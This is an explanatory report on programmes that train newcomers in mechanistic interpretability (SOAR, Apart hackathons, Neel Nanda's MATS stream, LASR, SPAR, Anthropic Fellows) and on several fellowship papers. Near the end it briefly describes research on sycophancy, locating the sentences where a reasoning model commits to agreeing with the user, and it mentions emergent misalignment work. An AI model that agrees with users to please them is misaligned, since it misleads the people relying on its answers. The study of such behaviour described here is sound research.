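Some teams kept working for months after August, and at least four papers appeared at workshops or similar sessions. Most of the participants involved were publishing for the first time. The papers list 27 authors, presumably including some mentors, so at most about a quarter of the people who finished had published by the time of the retrospective. EleutherAI said more papers were coming.

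Only one of the four papers is clearly about the inside of a language model. Ayesha Imran and Soham Chatterjee used directions in a model's activations to help detect and limit false statements. The other papers are about continuing piano music, compressing audio, and how models that combine images and text handle spatial information. SOAR is therefore weak evidence about getting into interpretability, but it shows that a free online programme can help some beginners produce a workshop paper.

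Interpretability had a much clearer place in the second round of EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, in 2026. The programme's page lists nine interpretability projects, although some are far from the research described so far, such as one on matching images of the same galaxy from different telescopes. Participants work 6 to 30 hours a week for five weeks, depending on the project, for a total of 30 to 150 hours.

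One of the nine is a replication. Two studies had produced different results on whether sparse autoencoders find the same features when researchers train them from different random starting points. One or two participants train several autoencoders on a small model, measure how many features they share, try other ways of measuring the overlap, and publish the results as a blog post. Beginners often find it hardest to choose the question, the model and the first experiment. The mentor has already made these choices, so participants get less practice at them than they would at a hackathon.

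### Reach and supervision

These formats reach many people whom a residential programme would miss, because participants can try research without moving to London or Berkeley or giving up a job. Apart's hackathon takes almost anyone, since it can add another 100 participants without finding anyone to supervise them. SOAR depends more on mentors, and it turned away more than 70% of its applicants in its first year because each project could only hold so many people.

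The drawback is that errors survive until the deadline. Foote's mistake about the direction in which the model processes text was simple, and a mentor who looked at the code on Saturday might have spotted it in minutes. Nanda also commented on the " an" entry only after Miller and Neo had submitted it. Both projects improved because the participants kept working after the deadline, but someone who stops on Sunday may never find out which parts of their report were wrong.

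Results from a more recent Apart hackathon, with 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and Asia, hint that more supervision could help. The organiser in Bogotá arranged for experts to be available throughout the weekend, and believed that no other site had done so. Of the 33 people who came, 25 submitted a report, though most had never done AI safety research. They produced 11 of the hackathon's 216 reports, and three of the 11 scored in the top 5%, where about 0.5 would be expected on average. But the site had drawn 179 applications, so its participants may have been unusually strong or determined, and 11 reports are too few to separate the effect of the mentors from that of the people.

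SOAR gives its participants a mentor from the start, but mentors often have to divide their time among several people or projects. In 2025 there were about 12 people per project at the beginning. In 2026 seven of the nine interpretability projects had room for at most five people, and four of those seven had room for only one or two. Gonçalo Paulo was the only mentor for three projects and co-mentored a fourth.

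## Neel Nanda's MATS stream and how it selects

A fellowship gives each newcomer far more of a mentor's time than a hackathon does, so it can take far fewer people. MATS, originally the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, is a nonprofit that pays its fellows to do AI safety research under senior researchers for about 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. By August 2026 MATS counted 631 alumni and more than 215 publications across all its subjects. Its summer 2026 round was its largest up to then, with places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

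Each stream at MATS has its own topic, and its mentors choose their own fellows. Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, supervises fellows while they write an interpretability paper. He selects them by having them do research for him, in increasing amounts. The round he opened in summer 2025 had four stages:

1. Application: about 12 hours of research, and 20 at most, on a problem of the applicant's choice.
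2. Exploration phase: five paid weeks online for about 32 people, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs.
3. Research phase: 12 paid weeks in Berkeley for about eight of them, again in pairs.
4. Extension: an optional 3 to 12 months to finish the paper and sometimes write a second.

Nanda set the application deadline at 29 August 2025. Publicity for a podcast interview with him listed the deadline as 12 September, so he may have extended it.

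### The 12-hour task

Applicants choose a question, investigate it, and send Nanda a write-up with an executive summary. They can spend up to two extra hours on the summary and as long as they like on general learning beforehand. Nanda provides a long list of suggested problems but accepts others. Applicants can also submit past interpretability work, which he holds to a higher standard.

Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant finds a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. He looks for good writing, technical skill, sensible choices about what to investigate, scepticism and pragmatism. An older description of the stream, MATS's *AI Interpretability*, calls the central skill "empirical truth-seeking", which means forming true beliefs about models by running experiments and working out what the results imply.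 It says Nanda was interested in people who were reasonably good at all the core skills and in people who were outstanding at one.

The task fits a whole research project into a few days. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the findings. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they expect to have a clear hypothesis while still exploring. During exploration, he advises running many quick experiments, plotting the results in different ways and repeatedly asking whether they are learning enough for the time spent.

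One of his examples of a hypothesis precise enough to test is that a chat model stores a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn. An applicant could test it like this (the design is only an illustration):

1. Write a few hundred prompts about cooking or law, and save the model's activations at the marker.
2. Train a linear probe to tell the topic from those activations.
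3. Train another probe on the activations at the last ordinary word of each prompt, as a baseline.
4. Copy the marker's activations from a cooking prompt into a run on a law prompt, and see whether the model starts writing about food.

If the first probe is right 95% of the time but the second does just as well, there is nothing special about the marker. If the patch in step 4 changes nothing, the model may not use the information stored at the marker, or it may also be getting the topic directly from the words of the prompt. The applicant could distinguish between these explanations by preventing the reply from attending to the original words, then patching again. If the reply now follows the patched topic, the model can use the information at the marker.

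An applicant who stopped at the 95% would show technical skill but little scepticism. Nanda wants researchers to look for alternative explanations, compare their methods with strong baselines and check for bugs. He thinks the best experiments are practical to run and distinguish clearly between several plausible hypotheses.

Nanda selects applicants by a task rather than credentials because he wants to find the most promising people, including those who don't look good on paper. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of an earlier round, includes a comment from Nanda that his admissions rely heavily on a work task and involve no interviews. He also admits that his assessments are "still super noisy".

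A work test like this is a sensible choice because it resembles the job more closely than a CV or an interview does. But the time limit only equalises the hours applicants spend on the problem. Someone who can prepare full-time for three months will know the tools far better than someone who studied in the evenings, and both will report 12 hours. The limit presumably also relies on applicants to count their hours honestly.

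Nanda doesn't seem to have published the number of applicants, so the share who get past this stage is unknown. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 429 applicants across all its streams and reported that mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, without saying which was Nanda's. *MATS fellow selection*, MATS's later analysis of its admissions, leaves him out of its per-stream figures because his process runs "parallel to MATS".

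Even so, applicants probably spend a lot of time on the task in total. Every hundred applications take 1,200 to 2,000 hours of research, most of it by people who will not get in. Nanda has tried to make the task worth doing whatever the outcome. Some unsuccessful applicants have told him they enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue a research career, though those who hated it are less likely to have written to him.

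### Language models in the application

Nanda strongly encourages applicants to use language models for code and writing, because he wants to know how well they will do as researchers, and researchers use these tools. Applicants remain responsible for the quality of what they send, and he rejects documents that read like "LLM slop".

In 2025 Nanda recommended Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He also prepared a file of about 600,000 tokens for applicants to give to Gemini. It contained important papers, tutorials, software documentation and source code, so applicants could ask questions without knowing which document held the answer.

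Under MATS's general rules, applicants may not use a language model to write any part of their application unless a particular form or work test permits it. MATS may disqualify applicants who break this rule.

In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda again described language models as fairly good at junior work, but thought people often used them too passively. For example, someone reading a paper could ask for questions that test their understanding, then for feedback on their answers, instead of asking for a summary. For important questions, he suggested asking several models and having one of them compare and combine the replies.

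The policy is realistic, but it makes applications harder to interpret. If a language model can do junior-level work, it can produce much of what a beginner would submit, including working code and readable prose. Better models will make this problem worse. Nanda may then learn more from an applicant's choice of problem, and from whether the applicant doubted a result that looked too good, than from the code. These signs would also become less informative if models became good at choosing problems and questioning results. A ban would help only if Nanda could enforce it, which is hard when people work at home.

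### Five weeks online

The exploration phase begins with three weeks of part-time preparation for a research sprint. Participants learn what they think they need, read papers, attend talks and work together on projects lasting a few days. They then work full-time in pairs on the two-week sprint, and Nanda bases his final choice largely on the results.

With 32 people, 16 pairs compete for about eight places. The sprint gives Nanda much more evidence than the application does. At 40 hours a week, each person spends about 80 hours on it, at least four times as long as on the application task, and has to collaborate, as they would in the research phase. But a joint project makes it harder to see who did what, so a good researcher with a badly matched partner may look worse than they are.

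Nanda is open about the costs of this phase:

- Competition. Participants are generally friendly, partly because they need partners, but some find it very stressful to know how few will advance.
- Lack of structure. Nanda provides advice and opportunities, but there is "one of me and 30+ of you", and participants have to organise their own time. He says this works very well for some people and badly for others.
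- Time zones. Most events take place between 5 and 8 p.m. in the UK. That is morning in Berkeley but the middle of the night in Tokyo. Nanda says participants can benefit without attending the events.
- Other commitments. People with a full-time job may struggle to find the time, especially for the sprint.

The stipend makes it easier for some people to take part. In winter 2023–24, when this phase was called the training phase, MATS paid 24 participants $4,800 each, equivalent to four full-time weeks at its rate of $30 an hour. Another 15 received no stipend because MATS was short of funding.

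### What a mentor supplies in 90 minutes

In the research phase, each pair meets with Nanda for 90 minutes a week and gets some help from him on Slack. The meetings total 18 hours over 12 weeks. MATS expects fellows to work 40 hours a week, so each fellow spends just under 4% of their working time in meetings with Nanda. With four pairs, Nanda spends six hours a week in these meetings, on top of running his team.

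He thinks so little time can be valuable because he contributes research taste, meaning judgement about problems and experiments. Taste is slow to learn because feedback is slow, but using it takes very little time. If a pair is about to spend two weeks on an experiment that can't distinguish between their hypotheses, an experienced researcher may see the flaw in five minutes.

Nanda says he helps fellows in four main ways. He helps them choose a good problem and decide when to abandon one. He helps them design experiments, suggests other explanations for their results and judges whether their evidence is strong enough. He points them to papers and techniques they have missed, so that they don't repeat existing work. He also expects to see progress each week and tells them when they are doing well, which some fellows value.

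Nanda thinks taste matters beyond the choice of problem, such as when a researcher decides whether a strange result deserves a day's investigation. He describes mentorship as a source of "supervised data", a machine-learning term for examples that come with the right answers. A fellow makes a decision, hears what Nanda would have done and can adjust without waiting for the project to fail. He still thinks people ultimately learn research by doing it.

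Nanda usually tells fellows to start writing about a month before a conference deadline. Writing often reveals gaps in the argument, and fellows need time to run the missing experiments. He also warns against choosing a question mainly because reviewers will like it, which is tempting in a programme where almost everyone is trying to publish.

Fellows have told Nanda that he is good at finding weaknesses in their work, generating ideas and keeping them motivated. They also say he expects them to work independently and can be blunt. He told Wiblin that supervising people is a very different skill from doing research, and that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst because they are too busy. Nanda is famous and busy by this field's standards, so the fixed weekly meeting matters.

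MATS's research managers also meet most fellows weekly to discuss plans and obstacles. A newcomer who needs daily technical help will still have to get most of it from a partner, other fellows or a language model.

### The results Nanda reports

Almost all the figures on the stream's results come from Nanda, who gave them while recruiting applicants. In 2025 he said he had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. He didn't make clear whether the 15 were among the MATS papers, many of which were too recent to have finished peer review.

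Nanda has variously said that the typical fellow, almost all recent fellows, or all recent fellows had published a paper as joint first author. In most versions, he said the paper was at a top machine-learning conference. These claims are compatible, but the one about all recent fellows is the least certain because many papers were still under review. Two fellows share first authorship of each paper, so four papers are enough for all eight fellows in a round to have one. Many fellows use the extension to finish their papers, which may take from a few months to more than a year after the sprint.

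Nanda also said that five of his eight fellows in MATS 8.0, the summer 2025 round, had minimal experience with mechanistic interpretability when they started. By the middle of the programme, some of the five had helped explain emergent misalignment, which ARENA's exercises now cover. Others had worked on new ways to interpret models that reason before they answer.

That is encouraging for people new to interpretability, but many of his fellows already had research experience. Ten of the 33 fellows in the four most recent cohorts that Nanda described in 2025 were PhD students, recent PhD graduates or postdocs in machine learning. Others, such as Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the indirect object paper, had written good interpretability papers before they arrived.

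In MATS 8.0, Nanda helped eight to ten of the people who left after the exploration phase write papers based on their sprint projects, and five found another MATS mentor as a result of taking part. If that phase also had about 32 places, about 24 people didn't reach the research phase, and at least a third of them still wrote a paper with his help. Nanda doesn't say how many of these papers passed review.

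The post *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (Caples, Nainani and colleagues, 2025) is an interim report on a project that began in an earlier round's sprint. It proposes a way to find circuits of sparse autoencoder features in a language model far larger than GPT-2 small.

Nanda also says the median participant rates the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. He doesn't say how many people answered or when. Participants had to guess how valuable the alternative would have been, just as ARENA's participants had to guess how long self-study would have taken.

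Nanda counted seven former fellows doing interpretability research at leading AI companies and two running research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. One of the two is presumably Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored in winter 2023–24. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists Bloom as the institute's Head of Model Transparency. Conmy was working for Nanda at Google DeepMind in 2025. He has since moved to Anthropic and mentors his own MATS stream.

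These are strong results for about 50 people, but they don't show how much the fellowship contributed. Nanda chooses people who have just done good research twice, once alone and once with a partner, and such people would often do well anywhere. The papers by people who did not reach the research phase are further evidence of this, although those people had his help too.

Nanda could test this better than most programmes can, because he ranks the sprint projects. Over several rounds, he could compare what the pairs who only just got in and those who only just missed had published two years later. The groups would be small. Some of those who missed would also have found other mentors, so the comparison would measure the value of the research phase over the next-best option. He could also publish how well scores on the 12-hour task predicted performance in the sprint. A weak relationship would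 suggest that the task is rejecting many good applicants.

### From 2023 to the Winter 2027 cohort

Nanda supervised unusually large groups early on. In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he discusses mentoring nine people at once through SERI MATS, as the programme was then called.

The current format was mostly in place by winter 2023–24. MATS set Nanda's deadline a week earlier than most other mentors' to leave time for a remote training phase before fellows arrived in Berkeley. MATS called this a month-long curriculum, but it lasted five weeks. For the first three weeks, participants watched Nanda do research live, heard lectures, programmed in pairs and discussed papers, including the one on indirect object identification. They also debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. A two-week sprint followed, and the pairs admitted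 to the research phase continued their sprint projects there.

| | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications due | 10 Nov 2023 | 29 Aug 2025 | 23 Dec 2025 |
| Online phase | five weeks, before January | 29 Sep–31 Oct | 2 Feb–6 Mar |
| Places online | 30 | about 32 | about 32 |
| Research phase | 8 Jan–15 Mar | 5 Jan–27 Mar | 1 Jun–21 Aug |
| Places in research phase | 10 | about 8 | about 8 |

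The numbers have changed little, but the process now takes much longer. The time from the application deadline to the end of the research phase grew from about four months in winter 2023–24 to seven or eight months in the two later rounds, mainly because of a gap of 9 to 12 weeks between the online and research phases. The gap gives people more time to leave a job or arrange a visa, but they have to commit, or keep other options open, much earlier.

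Nanda's stream has continued to take applications earlier than the rest of MATS. In *MATS applications research directions I'm currently excited*, he set a deadline of 28 February for summer 2025 and suggested topics such as small reasoning models. For the following winter, MATS wrote in *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* that the other streams would not open until late August. In *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, MATS's Vivian Ha (2025) repeated that the deadline is early because his stream has an intensive training phase.

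It is unclear whether the separate process continues for the Winter 2027 cohort, which starts on 19 January. The general process MATS describes for that cohort has no separate route for Nanda. Applicants had until 6 September 2026 to submit a general application with a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance on the technical track take one or two standard assessments of research taste and coding, then rank the streams they want to join. Mentors review these applicants in October and early November and may set their own interviews and work tests.

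MATS still lists Nanda as a mentor. His profile, MATS's *Neel Nanda*, says he has worked with about 60 fellows and is "excited to take on even more", but doesn't explain how to apply to him. The best sign that the sprint continues is Conmy's profile, MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, which appears alongside the Winter 2027 streams. In it, Conmy says he will interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with. But the summer 2026 listing included the same sentence, so MATS may just have left it in place.

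The lack of a separate route in the general instructions is also weak evidence, because MATS's summer 2026 page also listed Nanda's stream alongside the others, even though his stream had its own deadline and exploration phase that round. On the previous winter's timetable, the exploration phase for Winter 2027 would have begun by early October 2026, but neither Nanda nor MATS seems to have announced one publicly.

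## Fellowship projects followed from start to publication

Three interpretability papers and one software library are documented well enough to check how a fellowship of about three months works in practice: who did the research, who chose the question, how long the work took and how far the result can be trusted.

### An attention head that suppresses repetition

Wang and colleagues found that two late attention heads push GPT-2 small towards the wrong name in the indirect object task. This seems an odd thing for training to produce, and they left it unexplained. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explain what one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), does in ordinary text.

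According to the acknowledgements, the summer 2023 round of MATS provided funding and mentorship. Nanda was the main supervisor, and three people shared the lead. Two of them were already experienced. Callum McDougall had founded ARENA, and Arthur Conmy had co-written the indirect object paper. They identified the head's role. The third, Cody Rushing of the University of Texas at Austin, reached the same idea independently while studying how the model compensates for disabled heads.

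The team's example is the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared, here "love".
2. The head picks up this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", so the right continuation, "war", becomes more likely.

The team first checked this against the head's weights. When the residual stream strongly predicts a token, it points in that token's output direction, the list of numbers the model uses to calculate the token's logit. The team used each token's output direction as a query and compared it with every token's key. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the token's own key scored highest. The match was much weaker when they built the query from the token as an input, so the head responds to what the model is predicting, not only to a repeat of the current word. They then calculated what the head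 writes when it attends to a single token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this covers, the team stripped the head down to the proposed mechanism. They kept its contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From those contributions, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit, and they replaced the rest with averages. They measured how far this moved the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

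D = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / p′(t))

Here p(t) is the normal probability of token t, p′(t) is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over all tokens. The share of the effect explained is

1 − D_stripped / D_deleted

where D_deleted is the divergence after replacing the head's entire direct effect with an average. If deleting that effect moved the predictions by 0.100 and stripping the head down moved them by 0.023, the explanation would cover 77%. The actual result was 76.9%, averaged over a large collection of web text similar to GPT-2's training data. On the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most, it was 88.1%.

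This is an unusually complete explanation of one part of a real language model, but the 76.9% figure has limits. It covers only the head's direct effect on the output, though that accounts for most of the head's contribution to the model's accuracy. The test also kept the head's real attention weights for the selected tokens. A stricter test, which restricted the head's query to the predictions it supposedly reads, recovered less of the head's effect. The team also couldn't say exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

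The result partly explains why GPT-2 small still performs so well when researchers disable the heads that copy the right name into the output. With nothing predicting the name, the suppressing heads stop pushing it down. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total rise in later components' contributions to the logit difference after the damage. The backup heads, which one of the first Apart hackathon's winning teams had also studied, by contrast start attending to the name and copying it when the usual heads stop. What triggers them remained unclear.

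On the indirect object task alone, the head had seemed to specialize in getting names wrong. *Copy Suppression* replaced that reading with a more general one. The team found heads with a similar attention pattern in GPT-2 medium, but had no mechanistic account of them and did not know why training produces such heads. Removing the original head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, so the head may limit the model's confidence, but this was only one of three theories the team proposed.

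The paper was online in October 2023, so the work took months even though its two lead authors already knew the model and the methods well.

### Sparse autoencoder features with holes in them

LASR Labs runs a full-time programme in London in which small teams each write a paper under a supervisor. It scheduled its 2024 round for the 12 weeks from 1 July to 20 September. In the first week, participants would assess about 12 possible projects, so they would have a say in their topic without having to invent one.

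One team from the programme found a basic flaw in sparse autoencoders. Its paper, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), has four equal lead authors, and the last author is Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda had mentored at MATS. At least one of the lead authors, David Chanin of University College London, was not a beginner. He is a co-author with Bloom of SAELens, the software the team used to train its autoencoders.

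The paper calls the features an autoencoder learns "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts they are supposed to match. Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept does not activate on some examples of it because a latent for something more specific activates instead. For example, a latent may activate on nearly every word that starts with S but not on "short", which has its own latent.

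Training encourages this because it penalises the total size of the active values. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two directions, "starts with S" and "short", at right angles and each of length 1. Two separate latents can rebuild it with a value of 1 each, for a total of 2. One latent pointing along the combined direction can rebuild it just as accurately with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The second solution has the lower penalty, so training pushes the "starts with S" latent to stay off for "short".

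The team demonstrated this with artificial data, where they knew the true features. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on activations made from four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the first latent stopped responding whenever both were present, and the second latent absorbed the first feature's direction. The team also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

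Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the team chose a property with an undisputed answer, a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, a few examples ("tartan" begins with T, "mirth" with M) and had it name the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at that word. The best-matching latents in autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already published never did as well as the probes.

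The "short" example shows why. In one layer 3 autoencoder, latent 6510 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Compared with latent 6510, its direction matched the S probe only about a fifth as well, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the letter. Switching off latent 1085 damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. After the team removed the S direction from it, switching it off made no significant difference. This is good causal evidence that the model was using the absorbed information.

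They turned the example into a measurement:

1. Find the latent that best detects a letter, or several if the concept has split (one for "L" and one for "l", for instance).
2. Collect the words on which the probe is right but all these latents are silent.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's correct answer, using a random 200 words if there are more.
4. Count an absorption if one latent's effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one's and its direction agrees at least slightly with the probe's (a cosine similarity above 0.025).

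The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of the letter's words that the probe correctly identifies. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained on two other models. It was more common in autoencoders with more latents and in those that allowed fewer latents to be active at once, but adjusting these settings did not get rid of it.

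The measured absorption rates depend on thresholds that the team chose by inspecting the data. The rates are probably too low, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent responds weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the information about the letter to another position. The finding that absorption exists is much more secure, because the artificial data, the proof and the tests on real models all support it.

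In practice, a latent can look reliable when it isn't. Someone who reads the texts that most activate latent 6510 will see words starting with S and have no reason to suspect that it doesn't activate on "short". A latent that seems to detect deception could have similar gaps. The team suggested several possible remedies but did not test them, which probably helped keep the project small enough for 12 weeks.

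The first version of the paper appeared in September 2024, the month the programme ended. A later version cites papers from the 2025 ICLR conference, so the authors were still revising it after the programme.

### Which sentences in a chain of reasoning matter

By 2025, many fellows were studying models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences in this reasoning that most influence the final answer. The acknowledgements credit MATS and members of Nanda's stream, and MATS's page for the paper lists Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar as the fellows. Nanda was the main supervisor, and Conmy, who had been a lead author of *Copy Suppression* two years earlier, proposed the central method. The two fellows did the research, engineering and writing.

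An obvious way to test a sentence is to stop the model just after it and demand an answer. This misses sentences that set up a useful calculation, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. Conmy's method lets the model carry on:

1. Keep the reasoning up to the sentence under study.
2. Have the model write many alternatives to that sentence, and discard those with nearly the same meaning.
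3. Let the model continue from each remaining alternative to a final answer.
4. Compare these answers with the ones the model reaches when the original sentence stays in place.

If the model answers correctly in 80 of 100 continuations with the original sentence but only 30 of 100 with alternatives, the sentence is very important, and the team would call it a thought anchor. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires generating a lot of text.

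The team applied it to 20 pieces of reasoning about 10 maths problems. The anchors were generally sentences that make a plan or deal with uncertainty, such as a decision to recheck something. Sentences of these two kinds made up less than 30% of the text, while calculation alone made up about 33%. The team used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into types, so these shares depend on how it classified them.

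Their most detailed example asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the right answer is 19. The model starts towards 20, and its chance of ending up with the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, and the next step is

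floor(log₂ 419,430) + 1 = 19

The model detects that this conflicts with 20, checks its arithmetic and then identifies the error. Requiring an immediate answer after sentence 13 does not reveal any of that sentence's importance.

Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model and found "receiver heads", attention heads through which many later sentences attend to the same few earlier ones. In the example, these heads focused on sentences that start a calculation or state a conclusion. In a third test, they blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. This linked the decision in sentence 12 to recheck with the point about 30 sentences later where the model detects the conflict.

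Three very different methods gave a similar picture, which is encouraging, but each has a weakness. Replacing the first mention of a plan changes little if the model would have made the same plan a few sentences later, so an important idea can look unimportant. The same can happen to an important head in activation patching. A sentence's position in the text also affects how much attention it receives, which makes the evidence from receiver heads harder to interpret. Blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training. The team called the work preliminary, which seems right for 20 pieces of reasoning and one detailed example.

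One reader of the forum version also asked how the method differed from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, an earlier paper that the team cites for resampling at individual tokens. Replying to another comment, Bogdan and Macar acknowledged that they had assumed the sentence was the natural unit, and said they had some supporting results but no formal ones.

The team was labelling sentences in April and May 2025, and the paper was online in June. Applications for Nanda's summer 2025 round had closed on 28 February, so the project may have started in that round's online phase, but the dates also fit an extension of the previous round.

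The same two fellows developed the idea further in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, since any one text is only a sample of what the model might have written. ML Anthology's page *Nanda, Neel* lists it as an ICLR 2026 paper. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a student workshop paper, also builds on the idea by looking for the sentences where a model commits to agreeing with the user. It covers four reasoning models and more than 200,000 alternative continuations. Linear probes detected these sentences with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the general approach is useful beyond maths problems, but doesn't confirm the original findings about planning sentences and receiver heads.

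### A fellowship project that produced a tool

Fellows can also build tools that other researchers use. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for making attribution graphs, which trace how a model's features lead to its output. Users can make graphs for popular open models, explore and label them in a browser, and change a feature's value to test whether it has the effect the graph suggests. Anthropic had already used the library to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in two small models.

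Anthropic Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library. Their mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, had worked on the research behind the method, so the fellows did not need to find a new question. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the browser interface. Hanna was already an experienced researcher and had led the "greater than" paper that came out of REMIX more than two years earlier.

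Anthropic planned for this first group to start in mid-March 2025 and stay for six months, and wanted every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. If the group started on time, the library came out about 11 weeks into the six months. It wouldn't appear in a count of papers, but it has probably been more useful to other newcomers than a typical paper. ARENA added attribution graphs to its exercises the following year. Neuronpedia has since reported a new version of the library and a joint study of circuit analysis by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research.

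The library had a clear specification because Anthropic's researchers had already published the method. Fellows who start with an open research question can take the same 11 weeks to find out that the question was a bad one.

### How three other fellowships organise the work

Programmes comparable to MATS differ most in how much time and money they give each participant. LASR Labs now runs for 13 weeks. Participants spend the first week comparing projects, then state their preferences, and LASR forms the teams. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and online, so people can take part alongside a job or a degree. In the Anthropic Fellows programme, Anthropic's researchers propose projects, which fellows choose and then shape with their mentors.

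| | LASR Labs, winter 2027 | SPAR, spring 2026 | Anthropic Fellows, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 weeks, full-time in London | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week online | 4 months, full-time |
| Supervision | One researcher per team of 3–4, plus LASR staff | A mentor with 2–10 hours a week | Anthropic researchers |
| Pay | £15,000, plus food and flights | None | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing |
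| Expected output | A submitted paper | Midterm and final reports, and a demo day | A public result, such as a submitted paper |

SPAR gives the mentors' hours in its appeal for mentors, and *Mentor*, a listing for its 2025 programme, describes the programme as voluntary and the two reports as mandatory. SPAR and LASR both last three months, but a SPAR participant puts in between 65 and 260 hours over 13 weeks, while a LASR participant working 40 hours a week puts in 520 and has two or three teammates doing the same. SPAR makes up for this by offering a wide range of projects, with more than 130 in spring 2026, 18 of them in mechanistic interpretability.

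LASR's stipend is about £1,150 a week, half of the £2,310 that Anthropic pays fellows in the UK. Anthropic's computing budget also lets fellows do interpretability research on models that a beginner with a free account could not run.

The programmes' success rates are hard to compare. LASR Labs said when advertising its 2024 round that four of the five teams in its previous cohort had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR. For its 2026 rounds, Anthropic said that more than 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers, which is easier than having one accepted. A later notice, the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, attributes the 80% figure to only one of the earlier cohorts. Both programmes' figures also cover AI safety in general rather than interpretability alone.

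### What happened in the MATS extension of 2024

The best evidence on how long fellows need comes from an older MATS cohort. After the ten-week winter 2023–24 round, 50 fellows applied for a four-month extension, which ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, and 36 got in. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and independent funding.

According to the MATS retrospective, fellows wanted more time because they generally felt that they had only just built momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from having results strong enough to publish. Many said the extension was often the only part of the programme where they produced work that outsiders could judge.

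About 75% of the fellows published a paper, a forum post or code. MATS says in its summary that 57% of those who published had their work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all fellows (0.75 × 0.57), but later says that about 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. In a cohort of 36, that would be about 15 people by the first account and about 21 by the second.

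The sample was smaller than either version implies. MATS received 16 responses to its survey at the end of the extension and 18 to a follow-up about five months later. The 75% figure could be exactly 12 of 16 people or 27 of 36, but no number of people out of 12, 16, 18, 27 or 36 rounds to 57%, so it isn't clear whom MATS counted. People with a paper to report may also have been more likely to respond. The safest reading is that around half of this selected group had a peer-reviewed paper by the end of 2024, nearly a year after they started.

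Some problems remained despite the extra time. Equal shares of respondents fell short of, met and exceeded their research goals. Mentors were less involved than in the main programme, and MATS's research managers took over some of the support. One group lost several weeks because nobody had introduced them to a former fellow whose project they were extending.

### How many of the weeks were really months

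Three months is a realistic time for a first public version if the team is strong and starts with a well-chosen problem. The absorption paper and the circuit-tracing library both came out within about 12 weeks. But the absorption paper had four lead authors, and if they worked full-time for the 11 weeks after choosing their project, they put in 44 person-weeks, close to a year of one person's work. That doesn't count their supervisor's time, the later revisions or what they had learned before they arrived.

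A peer-reviewed paper takes longer. The winter 2023–24 fellows who took the extension had almost seven months from their first day to the end of the programme, and some of their papers were presumably still in review after that. MATS now offers selected fellows a longer extension, of 6 to 12 months after the main 12 weeks. It says that fellows in its Anthropic stream often receive funding and mentorship afterwards to finish their papers.

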